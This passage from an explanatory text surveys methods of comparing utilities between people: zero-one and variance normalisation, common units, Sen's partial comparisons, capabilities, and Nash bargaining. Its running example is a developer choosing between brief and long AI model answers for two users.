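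### Each person's best and worst

A developer who doesn't want to choose anchor states can use a formula to choose them. *Zero-one normalisation*, which Schick proposed as a way to treat people alike, sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. Its defenders usually argue that it is fair. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) compares normalising utilities to giving every voter one vote. Without normalisation, maximising the sum of utilities favours people with the largest utility numbers, and a rule that protects the worst-off favours those with the smallest.

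Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reaches the same rule without appealing to fairness. He examines the view that a person's welfare is the extent to which the world matches their preferences, regardless of how they feel about it. On this view, people at the bottom of their own rankings have no satisfaction, so none is worse off than another. People at the top are likewise equally well off. Anyone who thinks Ben's worst state might be worse than Ana's must have in mind something other than preference satisfaction, such as pain.

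The argument needs more than simple rankings. Hausman thinks rankings let us identify only the top, the bottom and an undifferentiated middle. Counting the alternatives above and below a state doesn't help, because there is no correct way to divide the world into alternatives. We therefore need cardinal utilities with an upper and a lower limit, since otherwise every state is infinitely far from both ends.

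The scale must also cover everything a person has ever conceived of, so a developer who assigns a score of 1 to each user's favourite style of answer is not following Hausman's rule. On a scale from the worst life Ana can imagine to the best, the gap between brief and long answers would be tiny, and the developer could not work out its size from her chat history.

Hausman accepts that the rule has strange results. Suppose Ana's life is at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she then imagines a better life than any she had considered, which would be at 150 on the old scale. Her own life falls from 60% to 60/150 = 40% of the way up, so the rule counts her as worse off only because she imagined something better. Hausman blames this on the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction, not on the rule. If preference satisfaction were what matters morally, we would have to accept such comparisons.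 Since they are implausible, he concludes that welfare must be something else. He also rejects the reply that preference satisfaction is at least a good proxy for welfare, because preference satisfaction is too hard to measure.

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub (1996) argues that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She adds that if a theory of welfare must supply ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories have the same problem. Hedonism might be one of them, since Jevons doubted that feelings could be compared between people.

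### Other ways to give people an equal say

Sen objected that zero-one normalisation is not the only symmetrical rule. Another sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes their utilities for all the options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare several such rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They tentatively favour *variance normalisation*, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, as the developer did earlier with ratings, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance. They argue that this method most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. They developed it mainly for someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct, with theories taking the place of people.

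The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose there are four options, and each person's scale already runs from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only A and B have a chance of winning under the rules below.

| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 | 1.05 | B |
| Each person's utilities add up to 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | A |
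| Equal variance | 2.35 | 2.12 | A |
| Equal range over undominated options | 1.05 | 1.05 | Tie |

Ben's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible on this scale, because he finds half the options excellent and half worthless. Ana's standard deviation is about 0.43. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation increases Ana's more than Ben's, which is enough to put A ahead.

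The last rule, from Gonczarowski and Segev's *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2026), ignores *dominated* options. An option is dominated if some other option or lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody. Here B dominates C, and both A and B dominate D. Gonczarowski and Segev note that Arrow called zero-one normalisation "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding or removing dominated options can change its result.

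Variance normalisation has this problem too. If the developer deletes C from the list, Ben's standard deviation falls to 0.47 and Ana's rises to 0.46. The totals become 2.17 for A and 2.23 for B, so B now wins, although C was never going to be chosen. Ben could also make B win by lying. If he claims C is worthless to him, his standard deviation falls to 0.43 and B's total rises to 2.43. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on this research, every normalisation of this type has both defects unless it makes one person a dictator.

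Zero-one normalisation depends only on each person's best and worst options, so changing a third option can change how two others rank. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Welfarist Control Design*, a guide for engineers who automate shared systems such as power grids. Two people have costs of 2 and 4 under option x, 4 and 2 under option y, and 3 each under a third option. Each person's costs have a range of 2, so x and y tie. If the third option's costs change to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6. Dividing each cost by that person's range gives x a total of 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3 and y a total of 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3. Option x now ranks higher because its total is lower, although the original costs of x and y haven't changed.

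Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to normalise over all the decisions that might arise, and prove that normalising afresh for each decision can produce circles. Under the zero-one rule, for example, each person's favourite of two options gets 1 and the other gets 0, so adding up utilities is the same as counting votes. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then produce the same circle as under majority voting.

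They also think that the existence of these alternatives refutes Hausman's claim that only the zero-one rule can compare preferences. Hausman could reply that variance normalisation measures something else. In the example, it assigns 2.35 to Ana's favourite option and 2 to each of Ben's favourites, although each person would be fully satisfied by getting a favourite. Those numbers make sense as shares of influence over a decision, but they don't help a developer who wants to know who is better off.

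### A unit that nobody's preferences define

Caradonna and Raines, in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit of measurement outside people's preferences, such as the extra seconds of waiting in the earlier example. Their unit is a change that one can describe without knowing what anyone wants. It might add a litre of water to a bundle of goods, enlarge the whole bundle by a given percentage, or shift probability from bad outcomes to good ones. To serve as a unit for Ana, it must be something she always wants more of, and adding the same amount to two options must never reverse her preference between them. Utilities are comparable if the same unit works for everyone:

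uᵢ(x plus t units) = uᵢ(x) + t for every person i.

They prove that a planner has to add up people's utilities if the planner relies only on such comparisons, treats people alike and otherwise satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions.

No common unit can meet the definition if there is some situation that no change would improve for everybody. Ana and Ben would have no common unit if only the length of answers could change. But both would rather have an answer than none, so the developer has several units to choose from.

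One possible unit is an increase in the chance of an ideal answer instead of no answer. This gives the same scales as the anchor states above, so Ana gains 0.3 units from brief answers, Ben loses 0.2, and brief answers have the higher total. Another possible unit is an increase in the chance of a *brief* answer instead of no answer. A brief answer instead of no answer is worth 0.8 to Ana on her old scale and 0.4 to Ben on his. In the new unit, her gain is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and his loss is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so long answers have the higher total. Both units are objective, in that they don't depend on anyone's preferences, and both are good for both people. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several units qualify, the planner needs further economic or moral reasons to choose one.

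Their theory implies that if everyone follows expected utility theory and people's preferences are varied enough, a common unit can lead only to a weighted sum of expected utilities, a sum of their logarithms, or a mixture of the two. This rules out adding up the squares of utilities, for example. Zero-one normalisation is one of the weighted sums, and its unit is an increase in a person's chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst.

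Caradonna and Raines also show that money may not be a common unit. They imagine three households, one twice as rich as the others, and two taxes that raise the same revenue from different goods. One way to measure a household's welfare in money is by the income that, at fixed reference prices, would make it as well off as it is now. By this measure, the first tax costs the households 1.55 in total and the second 1.31, so the second is better. But in this example, the amounts of money have no common unit of the kind they require. A proportional increase in everything a household consumes does qualify, and with this unit the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, so the first tax is better.

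The money measure gives the richest household's losses two and a half to three times the weight of the others', and that household mostly buys the good that the first tax falls on. The proportional unit removes this extra weight by treating a 1% rise in consumption as equally valuable to rich and poor. Someone who thinks that 1% matters more to a household that can barely afford food would reject that unit too.

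### A range of exchange rates

All these methods produce an exact rate of exchange, which a decision may not need. Sen proposed in 1970 that comparisons could be partial. Pivato (2010) cites Sen's example of the emperor Nero in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. People can confidently say that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome did not outweigh the losses of all the other Romans, without knowing how his pleasure compares with any particular Roman's loss.

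Sen's model uses a set of possible weights. One option is better than another if its weighted total is higher for every weight in the set, and if different weights give different answers, the two options remain unranked. On the developer's original scales, brief answers give Ana 0.3 and cost Ben 0.2. If w is the weight on Ben's utility, brief answers are better when

0.3 > 0.2w,

that is, when w is below 1.5. If the developer is sure that w lies between 0.5 and 1.4, brief answers win and the exact weight doesn't matter. If w could be anything from 0.5 to 2, the ranking is left open.

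Partial comparisons can still help when they don't identify the best option. Suppose the assistant can also give medium answers, with a utility of 0.68 for Ana and 0.58 for Ben.

| Weight on Ben | Brief | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.84 | 1.70 |

Medium answers beat long ones at every weight w from 0.5 to 2, so the developer can drop long answers. Brief answers beat medium ones only if w is below about 0.67. To choose medium answers because they are never much worse than brief ones, the developer would need an additional rule about how to act under uncertainty, which Sen's ranking does not provide.

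The developer also stipulates the range, though this is a weaker assumption than an exact rate. Suppose the developer thinks Ben's face might be anything from as expressive as Ana's to half as expressive. The weight then runs from 1 to 2, which includes 1.5, so the developer can't tell from the camera whether brief answers are better than long ones. A developer who wanted to favour brief answers could stop the range at 1.4, and it would be hard to show that this was wrong.

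Pivato argues that people have some ability to compare different minds, since they compare their own past and future selves. Someone who has recovered from depression can often tell that they are better off now, even though the illness had changed what they wanted. Someone deciding whether to start therapy has to judge how they would fare with a somewhat different psychology. Pivato thinks that if people can do this, they can plausibly make some comparisons with others. However, Ana has no memories of being Ben, as she does of being her younger self, so her comparisons with him are likely to be less precise. This is consistent with Pivato's view, since he claims only that such comparisons are approximate.

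### Resources and opportunities

The developer could also compare people by something other than welfare. The philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1971 that a theory of justice should compare people's shares of *primary goods*, which are things people need whatever their aims, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income. Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. He proposed comparing their *capabilities* instead, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as moving about or taking part in the life of the community.

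For the assistant, equal shares of primary goods might mean equal access, speed and accuracy. If Ana and Ben both get their answers as text within two seconds, they have equal shares. But if Ben is blind and has no screen reader, he can't use his answers. Under a standard based on capabilities, what matters is whether each of them can find out what they need to know, so Ben would count as worse off.

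Both standards avoid some of the problems with ratings, because low expectations like Ben's can't hide the difference in quality between his service and Ana's. List points out that comparing people's incomes, or their access to education or health care, is straightforward apart from practical difficulties, though an easy comparison can still be morally irrelevant.

The difficulty returns when there is more than one good. Suppose the assistant takes ten seconds to answer Ana and is right 90% of the time, while it takes two seconds to answer Ben and is right 80% of the time. To say who has the better service, the developer needs an index that converts seconds into percentage points. Pivato attributes this objection to Arrow, who raised it in 1973, and asks why the same index should apply to two people with very different goals. Ana may care mainly about accuracy and Ben about speed. The developer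 could give each of them a personal index to reflect this, but would then have to compare their two scales, which is the same problem as comparing their utilities.

As with partial comparability, one can leave some cases unranked. If Ben gets answers that are both slower and less accurate, his service is worse on any index that counts speed and accuracy as good. Intangible goods such as dignity and autonomy are harder to handle because they have no obvious objective measure.

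These standards also miss part of what welfare was meant to capture. Ana and Ben could have identical access, speed and accuracy while the assistant's tone makes Ben miserable, and a developer who looked only at resources would see no reason to change anything.

### Unanimity, voting and bargaining

A procedure can sometimes produce a decision without comparing welfare, resources or opportunities. The most cautious procedure is unanimity, where the developer makes a change only if no user objects. This works for fixing faults that bother everyone, such as crashes, but when users disagree it gives great power to whoever chose the starting point. If brief answers are already the default, Ana can keep them forever by objecting to every change. If the developer had started with long answers, Ben could have blocked the change to brief ones.

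Voting can settle disagreements of this kind, but it ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, so 51 users who slightly prefer brief answers would outvote 49 who badly need long ones. Ranked voting has similar limits. Reward models trained on pooled preferences already resemble ranked voting, since in the ideal case they rank answers by Borda score.

Bargaining takes the strength of each person's preferences into account. In the solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, the developer calculates each person's gain over a benchmark and chooses the option with the largest product of gains. If the benchmark is no answer, brief answers score 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and long ones 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the developer chooses brief answers. Doubling Ben's utilities doubles both products, to 0.64 and 0.60, so the unit of his scale doesn't affect the choice.

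This requires the developer to stipulate a benchmark. Suppose Ana and Ben already have an older assistant that gives each of them a utility of 0.3 on their own scale, and the developer measures their gains from that. Brief answers now score 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and long ones 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so long answers win. Ben gains only 0.1 from brief answers, and one small gain pulls the whole product down. Ana would prefer the first benchmark, and Ben the second.

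Hall and colleagues show how an engineer might choose between such rules. When a power grid can't carry all the electricity from rooftop solar panels, its operator has to tell some owners to cut their output. If the operator knows what a lost unit of electricity costs each owner, it can minimise the total cost. If it can tell only which owners are worst affected, it can protect them. If owners differ in ways the operator can't check, Hall and colleagues recommend Nash's rule, with a complete shutdown as the benchmark. They also want the engineer to publish the comparison behind the chosen rule, so the owners can see its assumptions.

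A shutdown is a natural benchmark for solar panels because it is the worst outcome for any owner. An assistant has no equally obvious benchmark. Users might accept getting no answer, the older assistant or a competitor's product as the benchmark, and each choice would benefit different people.

### Separate settings

The most attractive way to avoid the comparison is to give Ana brief answers and Ben long ones. Each gets the style they prefer, and the developer doesn't need to know who gains more. Whenever a service can easily vary between users, this is probably better than any of the rules above.

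Letting users choose their own style requires them to know what is good for them and to say so. Many people never open a settings menu, so the developer still has to choose a default. If the assistant picks a style automatically, it needs some signal of what each user wants, but that signal only has to match that user's own preferences.

Separate settings also don't help people outside the conversation, such as Ana's sister, and users still share the developer's time, money and computers. Suppose the developer has 100 hours for improvements. Fifty hours would raise the assistant's accuracy from 60% to 80% in Ben's language, or from 95% to 96% in English. The developer could give each language equal effort, or spend all 100 hours on Ben's language, which might bring it to 85%. The second fifty hours would therefore add five points in Ben's language or one point in English. If English has twenty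 times as many users, the one point produces more correct answers in total. The developer must then decide whether those answers matter as much to people who already have a good service as the extra five points do to people like Ben.
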